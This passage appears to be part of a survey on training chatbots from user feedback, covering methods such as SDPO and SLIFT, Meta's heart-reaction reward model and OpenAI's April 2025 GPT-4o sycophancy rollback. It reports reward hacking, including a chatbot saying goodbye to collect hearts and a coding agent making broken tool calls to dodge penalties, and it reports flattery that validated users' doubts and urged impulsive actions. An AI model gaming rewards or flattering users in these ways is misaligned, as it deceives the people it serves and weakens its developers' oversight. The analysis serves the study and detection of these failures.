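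The main test used 100 people with long histories in WildChat. OpenAI's o3 read each person's earlier conversations, then compared the model's answers in later ones with ChatGPT's original answers. The table shows win rates against ChatGPT when the prompt contained no persona, along with scores on two standard benchmarks. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for answer length.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Personalisation | Overall, as the user | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
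|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Fresh rewrites, no feedback | 52.5 | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| User-guided rewrites | 54.6 | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Generic rewards | 52.7 | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| User-based rewards | 61.0 | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Most of the improvement came without any user feedback. Training on fresh rewrites raised the overall win rate by 13.8 points, and adding users' feedback raised it by another 5.7. On the standard benchmarks, feedback added about one point or less. Personas clearly improved personalisation but had almost no effect on the standard benchmarks. The paper's headline gain of 22.4 points for user-guided rewrites is larger because the trained model had a persona in its prompt, while the untrained model it was compared with did not.

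In a human study, ten people each judged 50 answers and preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They didn't compare RLHI with the fresh rewrites, so the study doesn't show how much the feedback itself helped. The o3 judge did make that comparison, but it was given a summary of each user's history that resembled the personas used in training, and this resemblance may have favoured RLHI.

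Filtering mattered more than anything else Jin and colleagues varied. With it, user-guided rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user evaluation and 17.7 on the standard benchmarks, compared with only 2.5 and 3.3 without it. The filter used a ready-made reward model, so the result depends heavily on judgements that didn't come from these users. Training on a few conversations from each of 1,268 users also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten heavy users.

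The complaints also didn't quite match the answers. To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept the users' messages but had Llama regenerate the chatbot's replies. A user who asked ChatGPT for more detail may therefore appear to be complaining about a Llama answer that was already detailed. Complaints that users had made about Llama's own answers might have helped more.

A separate test on reasoning used simulated users. The researchers took 10,000 faulty maths solutions in which human annotators had marked the wrong steps, and generated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". After training on rewrites guided by these comments, the model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The comments contained no corrections, so knowing where the mistake was may have been enough. But the simulated users knew which step was wrong,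 and the paper reports no result for fresh rewrites in this test.

### Learning from the answer the model would have given

Rewriting produces a whole new answer, including many changes that nobody asked for. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* avoids this with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which keeps the original answer and calculates how the user's next message would have changed the model's probability for each token in that answer.

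Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only YES or NO. SDPO gives the model the original request again, with the complaint added as a message from the future, and makes it score its old answer one token at a time. The score for token i is

A_i = log( π(y_i given x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i given x, y_<i) )

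where x is the conversation up to the answer, o is the user's next message, y_i is the token and y_<i is the part of the answer before it. If the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.7 to 0.84, that token scores +0.18 and becomes more likely. If it cuts the probability of the comma from 0.6 to 0.06, the comma scores −2.3 and becomes less likely. The update therefore targets the point where the answer went on too long.

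The same idea can be written as a loss:

loss = sum over i of KL( π(· given x, y_<i) ‖ π̄(· given x, o, y_<i) )

The dot stands for every possible next token, and π̄ is the same model with the user's message in its context, held fixed during the update. At each position, training moves the model's ordinary predictions towards those it would make after seeing the message. The method depends on how well the model understands that message, because no stronger model or separate reward model corrects its misreadings.

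The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. The logged answers came from OpenAI's models rather than the four being trained, so the data were off-policy and the loss was an approximation.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
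| Olmo3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

IFEval checks instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Most of the gains are small. The largest was for Qwen3-4B, the model the researchers used to choose the learning rate, but its score on hard maths and coding prompts fell. When they trained Qwen3-8B on random WildChat conversations instead, AlpacaEval rose by only 1.4 points and the hard-prompt score fell by 0.6.

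Unrelated messages should do little harm, because they barely change the probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, the user responded to an email draft by asking the model to multiply two numbers, and scores stayed close to zero throughout the draft. In another, a request for a more formal tone strongly penalised words like "Hey". But these are selected examples. Training on the same conversations with the users' messages shuffled would show how much of the benchmark gain came from what users wrote.

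SDPO can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences, Qwen3-4B soon adapted to the new ones. The model that simulated the user also judged the results, so real people may be harder to satisfy. Quick adaptation is also risky because SDPO can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe answers.

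The form of the feedback affects how well this kind of training works. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on maths problems and varied the feedback it received after each attempt. Average accuracy reached 30.6% with a complete reference solution and 35.8% with a critique that copied the model's correct steps and changed only the wrong ones. The reference solution used different wording and methods, so it lowered the probability of almost every token, even in correct answers. A user who pastes in a complete replacement could cause the same problem, while one who points to a single line would give a cleaner signal. But the evidence is thin because the critiques came from a stronger model that had the solution, there were only 30 test problems, and Kara and Ersoy reported each method's best score on them.

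### Requirements by default, refinements on condition

SDPO uses everything in the user's message, including optional wishes. Li and colleagues try to keep those wishes out of the model's default behaviour with a method called SLIFT. It sorts the points in each message into Fix, Spec and Null, and trains on the first two separately. SLIFT adds two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to a frozen model.

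The first adapter, the Generalist, learns only from Fixes. Its loss is

loss = average over i of [ KL( G_i ‖ H_i ) + λ × KL( G_i ‖ B_i ) ]

G_i is the Generalist's prediction for the next token, given only the request and the logged answer so far. H_i is the frozen model's prediction when also given the Fixes, and B_i is its prediction without them. The first term is the SDPO loss, limited to what every good answer needed. The second term, with λ set to 0.5, discourages other changes to the model's behaviour.

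The second adapter, the Specialist, reads the request and the Generalist's answer. It outputs either KEEP, which leaves the answer alone, or APPLY with a short list of changes, which the Generalist then makes once. The training examples come from Specs, but only where something in the request or the answer makes the change relevant. The loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning:

loss = −(1/N) × sum of log S(z given x, y)

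Here z is the correct output, x the request, y the Generalist's answer, S the Specialist's probability and N the total number of tokens in the correct outputs. In one example, a user wanted an email asking a manager for feedback on a dashboard. The Generalist's draft covered everything, and the Specialist suggested a shorter opening and two bullet points so a busy manager could scan it.

Li and colleagues trained two models on 15,000 real exchanges from WildFB and compared SLIFT with three other methods. For supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the untrained model rewrote the logged answers with access to the users' feedback.

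| Training | IFEval, Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen3-8B | IFEval, Ministral3-14B | AlpacaEval 2, Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on rewrites | 81.8 | 43.4 | 64.7 | 62.5 |
| DPO on rewrites and originals | 82.0 | 43.8 | 65.0 | 62.9 |
| SDPO | 79.8 | 41.8 | 63.5 | 60.8 |
| SLIFT, Generalist only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| SLIFT | 86.4 | 47.7 | 69.7 | 66.4 |

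SLIFT improved the models by two to four points, while the other three methods all made them worse. SLIFT hardly changed their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

It is less certain that separating Fixes from Specs caused the gain. Qwen's Generalist scored 44.6 on AlpacaEval when trained on both and 47.0 when trained on Fixes alone, which supports the separation. But Ministral's scores were 64.6 and 64.3, so adding the Specs did no harm. The Specialist also gives the model a second attempt at some answers (about 12% of them for Ministral on AlpacaEval), which the other methods did not. A generic instruction to revise might have produced part of the improvement. KEEP was clearly important, though. Without examples of when to leave an answer alone, Ministral's IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 57.6.

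SLIFT gained more from simulated feedback, raising Qwen's average score from 49.2 to 55.9 on MemoryBench, where a language model plays the user. Li and colleagues used another model to check whether each user's first feedback was relevant, justified, specific and possible to act on. In this check, 97.0% of the simulated feedback met all four conditions, compared with only 50.4% of the real feedback. Matching the two sets for type of task barely narrowed the gap. A method that works with simulated users is therefore likely to do less well with real ones.

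### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons are lined up.

| Work | What the model learns from | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini's rewritten answers, copied whole | Its fresh answers to the same requests | MT-Bench: −0.01 to +0.55; WildBench: −4 to −20 |
| Jin and colleagues, rewrites | Filtered pairs of its own rewritten and original answers | The same method with fresh rewrites | AlpacaEval: +0.5; Arena-Hard: +1.2; user evaluation: +5.7 |
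| *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* | Its own predictions in hindsight | The untrained model | AlpacaEval: +0.9 to +8.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Its own predictions given the Fixes, plus conditional changes | The untrained model | AlpacaEval: +2.5 to +3.2 |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the feedback's content. In both, the content adds little on standard benchmarks, and the results differ mainly in whether it does harm. RLHI's clearest benefit was on a test where knowing the user improves the score. That would make sense if much of the feedback is about users' own wishes, which are useful in later conversations with the same person but irrelevant to a stranger's fully specified request.

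Three differences in method could explain why rewriting did harm in one study but not the other. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that scored below the original, while Liu and colleagues kept theirs, even though the reward model scored most of them lower than new answers generated from the request alone. DPO also learns from the difference between two answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy the whole of one answer. Finally, the personas let RLHI tie some wishes to the users who had expressed them. Filtering probably matters most, since RLHI gained little without it and DPO on unfiltered rewrites failed in Li and colleagues' test.

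SDPO's results conflict more directly, because it improved Qwen3-8B in its own paper and damaged it in the comparison with SLIFT. Noisy feedback can't fully explain the difference, because the original researchers got small gains even from random WildChat conversations. Li and colleagues trained an adapter and used different conversations. They also started from a lower AlpacaEval score for the same model (44.5 instead of 49.3), so the test conditions evidently differed too. They may also have tuned their own method more carefully than its rivals. A third team would have to run both methods on the same data to resolve the conflict.

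The most useful check a developer can run before any large training run is to train two copies of the current model, one on answers rewritten to address a few thousand complaints and the other on fresh answers to the same requests, with the same filter for both. The developer then tests both copies on detailed requests from new users and on later conversations with the users who complained. If the rewritten answers help only in those later conversations, the feedback belongs in those users' personas and not in the model's default behaviour.

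## Training a reward model on emoji reactions

Most of the experiments in the last two sections used public logs of other companies' chatbots and tested the trained models on benchmarks. Meta could collect feedback on its own chatbot, Meta AI, and test new versions on its users. Han and colleagues describe how Meta did this with heart reactions. They trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart, used it to train a chatbot, and ran an A/B test. Hearts rose by up to 28%, but the chatbot also began saying goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation.

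### Choosing hearts over thumbs

The researchers first tested which reactions were associated with users returning. For each new user, they calculated the share of first-day answers that received each reaction (heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down) and checked whether the user was active 8 to 14 days later. They used a logistic regression that adjusted for other first-day behaviour, including the number of prompts and the use of image generation. The odds ratio for each reaction is the factor by which the odds of returning change when that reaction's share rises by ten percentage points. The last column applies these ratios to a hypothetical group in which 30% of users would otherwise return.

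| First-day reaction | Odds ratio | Share returning, instead of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 | 31.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 | 31.0% |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 | 28.5% |

All three associations were statistically significant. The researchers chose hearts because they had the strongest positive association and tended to appear on encouraging answers. Thumbs-down had a negative association of about the same strength, since 1/0.93 is close to 1.08.

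As with accepted code suggestions, this is only a correlation. People who enjoy chatting with an AI may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back, and adjusting for the number of prompts only partly corrects for this. Ten percentage points is also a very large change for a reaction that appears on about 0.1% of messages, since a 28% rise in hearts adds only 0.028 points. Even if hearts caused people to return, a rise of that size would bring back only about 45 more people per million in the example above.

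### Correcting for rare hearts

At a rate of 0.1%, a million randomly chosen messages would contain about 1,000 hearts. Han and colleagues instead built a dataset of a million examples in which 100,000, or 10%, had hearts. Wang, Zhang and Wang, in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, proved that when positive examples are very rare, a model's precision depends on the number of positives. A developer can therefore discard most of the negative examples without losing much precision, provided the remaining negatives still far outnumber the positives. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, advise that collecting more than about two to five negatives for each positive is seldom worthwhile, whereas Meta kept nine.

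Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart. The researchers put a classifier on top of Llama 3 8B and trained it with the same yes-or-no loss that WildReward applies to each of its grades. The classifier's score, p, estimates the probability of a heart.

Because hearts were 100 times as common in the training data as in real use, the scores are far too high to be real probabilities. The size of the error is easiest to see in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

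real odds of a heart = 0.001 / 0.999 = 1/999

odds in the training data = 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9

(1/9) / (1/999) = 111

The sampling therefore multiplied the odds by 111, and dividing by 111 recovers the real chance:

real chance = p / ( p + 111 × (1 − p) )

| Score | Real chance of a heart |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% |

A score of 0.5 means about a 1 in 112 chance of a heart, not an even chance. King and Zeng show that in logistic regression, correcting for this changes only the constant term. Here, the correction subtracts 4.7, the natural logarithm of 111, from every answer's log-odds. This doesn't change the ranking, so a developer who only wants the best of several answers can skip it.

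Correcting the scores to match the real heart rate can change which chatbot has the higher average. Suppose one chatbot's two answers both score 0.5, while another's score 0.9 and 0.05. The first has the higher average score, but the second would earn about four times as many hearts, because the answer scoring 0.9 has a 7.5% chance of getting one. Han and colleagues compared chatbots by average score, apparently without this correction, since their averages of 0.02 to 0.03 are far above the real heart rate of 0.001. Correcting each score before averaging would be safer.

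### Does the score judge the answer or the conversation?

The researchers tested the reward model on 5,000 conversations that took place after those in the training data. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Its scores correlated only weakly with answer length (0.10), which reduced the risk that training would simply produce longer answers.

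The 85% partly reflects the type of conversation rather than the quality of the answer, since hearts are more common in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing. This is a problem for training because the policy can change its answer but not the user's request.

Han and colleagues tested this on a public dataset of paired answers that annotators had compared. They randomly discarded one answer from each pair and trained a reward model on the remaining answers, each labelled good or bad. This model was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than a standard Bradley-Terry model trained on complete pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

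That result is encouraging for anyone who has only single ratings, but the experiment left out the main difficulty with hearts, which is that much of the information about whether a user will leave one is already in the prompt. In the experiment, the random choice made every prompt equally likely to come with a good or a bad answer, so the model had to learn from the answers. *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's later report on its character chatbots, found that models of user reactions relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. A more direct check would be to have people compare pairs of answers to real Meta AI prompts and measure how often the heart model agrees with them.

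### Three rewards with different weights

Hearts alone would have been a dangerous target, so the researchers combined three rewards. They used a version of Mixture of Judges, a method that Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, developed to limit reward hacking and handle conflicts between goals. Each reward had its own set of prompts:

- For helpfulness, a reward model trained on annotators' preference pairs scored answers to instructions and reasoning problems.
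- For safety, a reward model trained on annotators' judgements scored answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful ones.
- For hearts, the new reward model scored answers to prompts from Meta AI's users.

The policy was Llama 3 70B, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. At each step, it wrote four answers to a prompt, and the training used the scores to select one and make it more likely. A KL penalty limited how far the policy could drift. Each run took about 10,000 steps of 128 examples, or one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips.

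The researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts:

| Version | Helpfulness | Safety | Hearts | Hearts' share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 23% |

Adding a heart reward without changing the other weights reduced their share of the total. Helpfulness had 70% of the total weight in the baseline but only 54% in the aggressive version. Any loss of helpfulness could therefore come from optimizing for hearts or from giving helpfulness a smaller share of the weight. The researchers favour the second explanation because they found that answers with high heart scores generally had high helpfulness scores too. A fourth version with the same dilution but no heart reward would have distinguished between these explanations.

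### From predicted hearts to real ones

Before using the reward model for training, the researchers checked whether it could predict users' behaviour. They used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on their answers to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would make the score useful for rejecting a bad version before release. The researchers recommend using it for this, alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

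None of those ten versions was trained directly on hearts. Training on a score is a harder test of its predictions, because the policy may find answers that score well without pleasing users. Here the predictions were still reasonably accurate. The average heart score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and real hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%.

For the A/B test, Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. The percentages sound large, but hearts are so rare that the absolute numbers are small:

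| Version | Hearts per million prompts | Extra hearts | 95% confidence interval for the extra hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | – | – |
| Moderate | 1,097 | 97 | 7 to 187 |
| Aggressive | 1,280 | 280 | 187 to 374 |

The moderate version's interval almost reaches zero, and it is probably too narrow. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, but Meta had randomised users, and one user can send many prompts. Some users leave hearts often and others never do, so outcomes for the same user's prompts are correlated. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) explains that ignoring such correlation makes results look more certain than they are. The usual remedy is to total the hearts and prompts for each user and treat users as the independent units. If this widened the moderate version's interval by 9%, the interval would include zero. The aggressive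 version's interval would have to be three times as wide to include zero, so its gain is much more secure.

Even a real increase in hearts per prompt may not mean that more people were pleased. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so a chatbot can raise the rate by making conversations shorter. Suppose 1,000 conversations, each ten prompts long, produce ten hearts in total, a rate of 0.1%. If the chatbot ends each conversation after eight prompts and still gets ten hearts, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%. The aggressive version tended to end conversations early. The paper reports neither conversation length nor hearts per user, so it is unclear how much of the 28% increase came from shorter conversations.

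### What the extra hearts cost

The trained versions sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their answers were about the same length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Other measures got worse:

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
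| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as about 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but percentages of a Bradley-Terry score mean little because only the difference between two scores matters. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which implies that annotators would prefer its answer to the baseline's about 44% of the time. The moderate version scored 0.07 below, which implies about 48%. These conversions are rough because they use average scores, but they suggest a noticeable loss for the aggressive version and a small one for the moderate version.

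The heart model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since people seldom put a heart on an answer that turns them down. The researchers tried removing such examples with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they kept the data and relied on the safety reward, which didn't fully compensate. Both trained versions gave more unsafe answers and wrongly refused slightly fewer requests, which is consistent with a weaker tendency to refuse. The changes are small, though, and the paper doesn't give the number of test prompts. Correcting the labels, as Peng and colleagues did, might work better than removing examples.

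The table omits accuracy because the researchers didn't report testing it in the trained versions. They found that the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

The A/B results also don't include retention, although the researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with it. The researchers also didn't measure whether users solved their problems, trusted the chatbot more or felt better a month later. This gap matters most for relationship support and companionship, where hearts rose most. Someone may love a comforting reply that encourages them to put off a difficult conversation.

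### The "bye" habit and a possible repair

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. People who have enjoyed a conversation often leave a heart as they go, and the chatbot's last message is often a goodbye. The reward model learned that "bye" and hearts occur together, but it had no way to learn that the end of a pleasant conversation, rather than the word, might be the reason for the heart. Training then made goodbyes more common, including in conversations that weren't ending.

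When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version output a goodbye, and it did so again after each further message. It produced about 74 extra answers containing "bye" for every extra heart.

Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because they didn't see the moderate version repeat its goodbyes. But the moderate version used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and in one of the paper's examples it answers a user's greeting by saying it was nice chatting. Both versions also asked about half as many closing questions, such as "How can I help you further?" Cursor's coding agent had the opposite problem of asking needless questions.

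*CharacterFlywheel* found similar biases in thumbs-up reactions. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to the chatbot's clarifying questions, so the reward favoured long answers over questions. They also gave many thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where compliments and good wishes are common. The team linked this to the flattery that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. The team also trained a model to predict hearts but didn't use it.

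Lowering the weight on hearts reduces the habit but also gives up some of the gain. Han and colleagues propose a constraint instead: reward an answer for its heart score only if its helpfulness score is high enough. Suppose a user says hello and the policy writes three replies:

| Reply | Heart score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| A plain greeting | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| A warm greeting with an offer of help | 0.04 | 1.5 |
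| A fond goodbye | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The goodbye scores highest on the heart reward alone, and it could also win if the two scores were added together and hearts had enough weight. Requiring a minimum helpfulness score of 1 rules out the goodbye, so the warm greeting wins. If the user had just said good night, the goodbye would presumably be helpful enough to remain eligible. The framework that Meta adapted already allows such rules. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) describes training that maximises the average reward while requiring answers to satisfy constraints and limiting the policy's drift. Han and colleagues left testing the idea to future work.

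Choosing the minimum would be difficult. *CharacterFlywheel* found that preference models' scores aren't comparable between prompts, and that answers in longer conversations systematically score lower. A fixed minimum could therefore exclude every answer late in a conversation while allowing poor ones at the start. A better rule might require each answer to score at least as well as the baseline version's answer to the same prompt. Even then, the constraint would block only answers the annotators disliked, so flattering answers would pass if annotators enjoy flattery as much as users do.

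## How training on user approval goes wrong and how to detect it

Training on approval strengthens whatever raises approval, including behaviour that users would object to if they noticed it. Meta's chatbot, which was trained on heart reactions, developed a habit of saying "bye" this way, and Cursor's agent learned to avoid penalties by making broken tool calls. Both problems were easy to see on the right chart. Flattery is harder to catch because the users being flattered also provide the ratings.

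### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

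The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards OpenAI already used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't describe that reward or give any weights. An added reward can have this effect just by taking a share of the total weight, as Meta's heart reward did.

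OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of its required pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation that draws on accounts from more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the version, known internally as HH, was one of a handful of candidates, and that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI wrote in its post that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy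 in hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss it. If they are right, the company overruled the people who had found the problem, so a better test alone might not have stopped the release.

HH did well on both approval and return visits, so checking one against the other, as Meta did before choosing hearts, would not have exposed the flaw.

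### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

The dates, the added reward, the test results, the missing evaluation and the decision to release are facts about OpenAI's own process, but the cause is an inference. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. To establish the cause, OpenAI would have to retrain the same model without the thumbs reward and change nothing else, and neither post reports such an experiment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write more definitely that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

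The rollback gives reason to doubt that the new thumbs reward explains all of the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates, including that one, as too sycophantic. If the thumbs reward first appeared in April, something else had affected the March version. But it is unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. OpenAI's shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, presents them as a normal part of how the company shapes its models, and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

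In the two posts, OpenAI promised to:

- give long-term satisfaction more weight when it collects and uses feedback
- add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and improve its A/B tests
- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good
- give testers' impressions more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release
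- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations
- offer users more control, including a choice of personalities

The third promise is the most important because it addresses the decision that went wrong. How much the first helps depends on how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction, since HH would have passed a test that counted return visits.

### Should thumbs train models or only assess them?

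In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's longer account, Willison argues that the biggest mistake was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* blames the objective, arguing that the system learned to please customers immediately instead of helping them. Experts cited by Fortune (2025) saw no easy fix and considered sycophancy an industry-wide problem.

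Some critics go further and argue that companies should use thumbs ratings to assess models but never to train them, because a measure stops being independent evidence about a model once the model has been trained to improve it. An unexpected jump in approval is a reason to investigate if thumbs ratings play no part in training, but training on them is meant to produce such a jump.

That is a good argument for holding some ratings back, but a ban on training on ratings wouldn't have been enough in April 2025, because OpenAI also used approval to choose between finished candidate models. Picking the model users like best is a weak form of optimisation, and it can favour flattery even if no thumbs ratings were in the training data.

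There is also a case for keeping user ratings. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users see failures that outsiders can't, such as code that breaks in their own project. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), about a video recommender, argues that real reactions are less open to reward hacking than a reward model's predictions of them. In its A/B test, training on users' reactions raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for a reward model. But watch time is a form of user approval, so the test couldn't show whether people later regretted what they watched.

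A compromise would be to use thumbs-down ratings to find conversations worth reading, then train on a reviewer's judgement of each. A thumbs-down from a user who disliked an honest correction would then not directly train the model. This costs more than training on the ratings themselves and covers far fewer conversations.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI continued to train on user reactions. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that decides which model answers each request. The company trains the router continuously on signals that include users' preferences, when users switch models, and measured correctness.

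OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models to be less sycophantic by scoring how sycophantic their answers were in conversations typical of real use and using that score in the reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the average score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users.

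These are large improvements, and the A/B result is reassuring because it comes from real conversations. However, OpenAI doesn't state whether the tests and the training used the same scorer. If so, the model may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that the scorer detects. Having people re-score a sample would settle this.

In May 2025, OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release checks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (October 2025) describes an update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. It also includes new evaluations for emotional reliance, which OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly.

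The system card for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, describes another check. Before release, OpenAI took recent conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically to estimate how often it would produce disallowed content. The same procedure would work for sycophancy, and it doesn't expose users to the new model. But an older model wrote the earlier answers, so the check can't show where a 50-turn conversation with the new model would end up.

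The commercial pressure has also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Yet when OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed another 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but daily use is still poor evidence that a chatbot is doing someone good.

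### Annotators reward agreement too

If paid annotators also prefer answers that agree with the user, replacing users' votes with theirs would not remove the problem. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then predicted the crowdworkers' choices with the formula

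P(A preferred to B) = σ( α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ )

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature, and σ is the same logistic function as in KTO. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that weren't used to fit it. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

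A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. For each, the researchers generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these persuasive answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above them, but for the most difficult misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who didn't hold these beliefs themselves, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Users who do hold them would probably be easier to persuade.

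Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model reduced how often the answers repeated users' mistakes. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can't be the only source.

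In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. They had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and then rate how far each answer endorsed it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

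| Conversations | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public site) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
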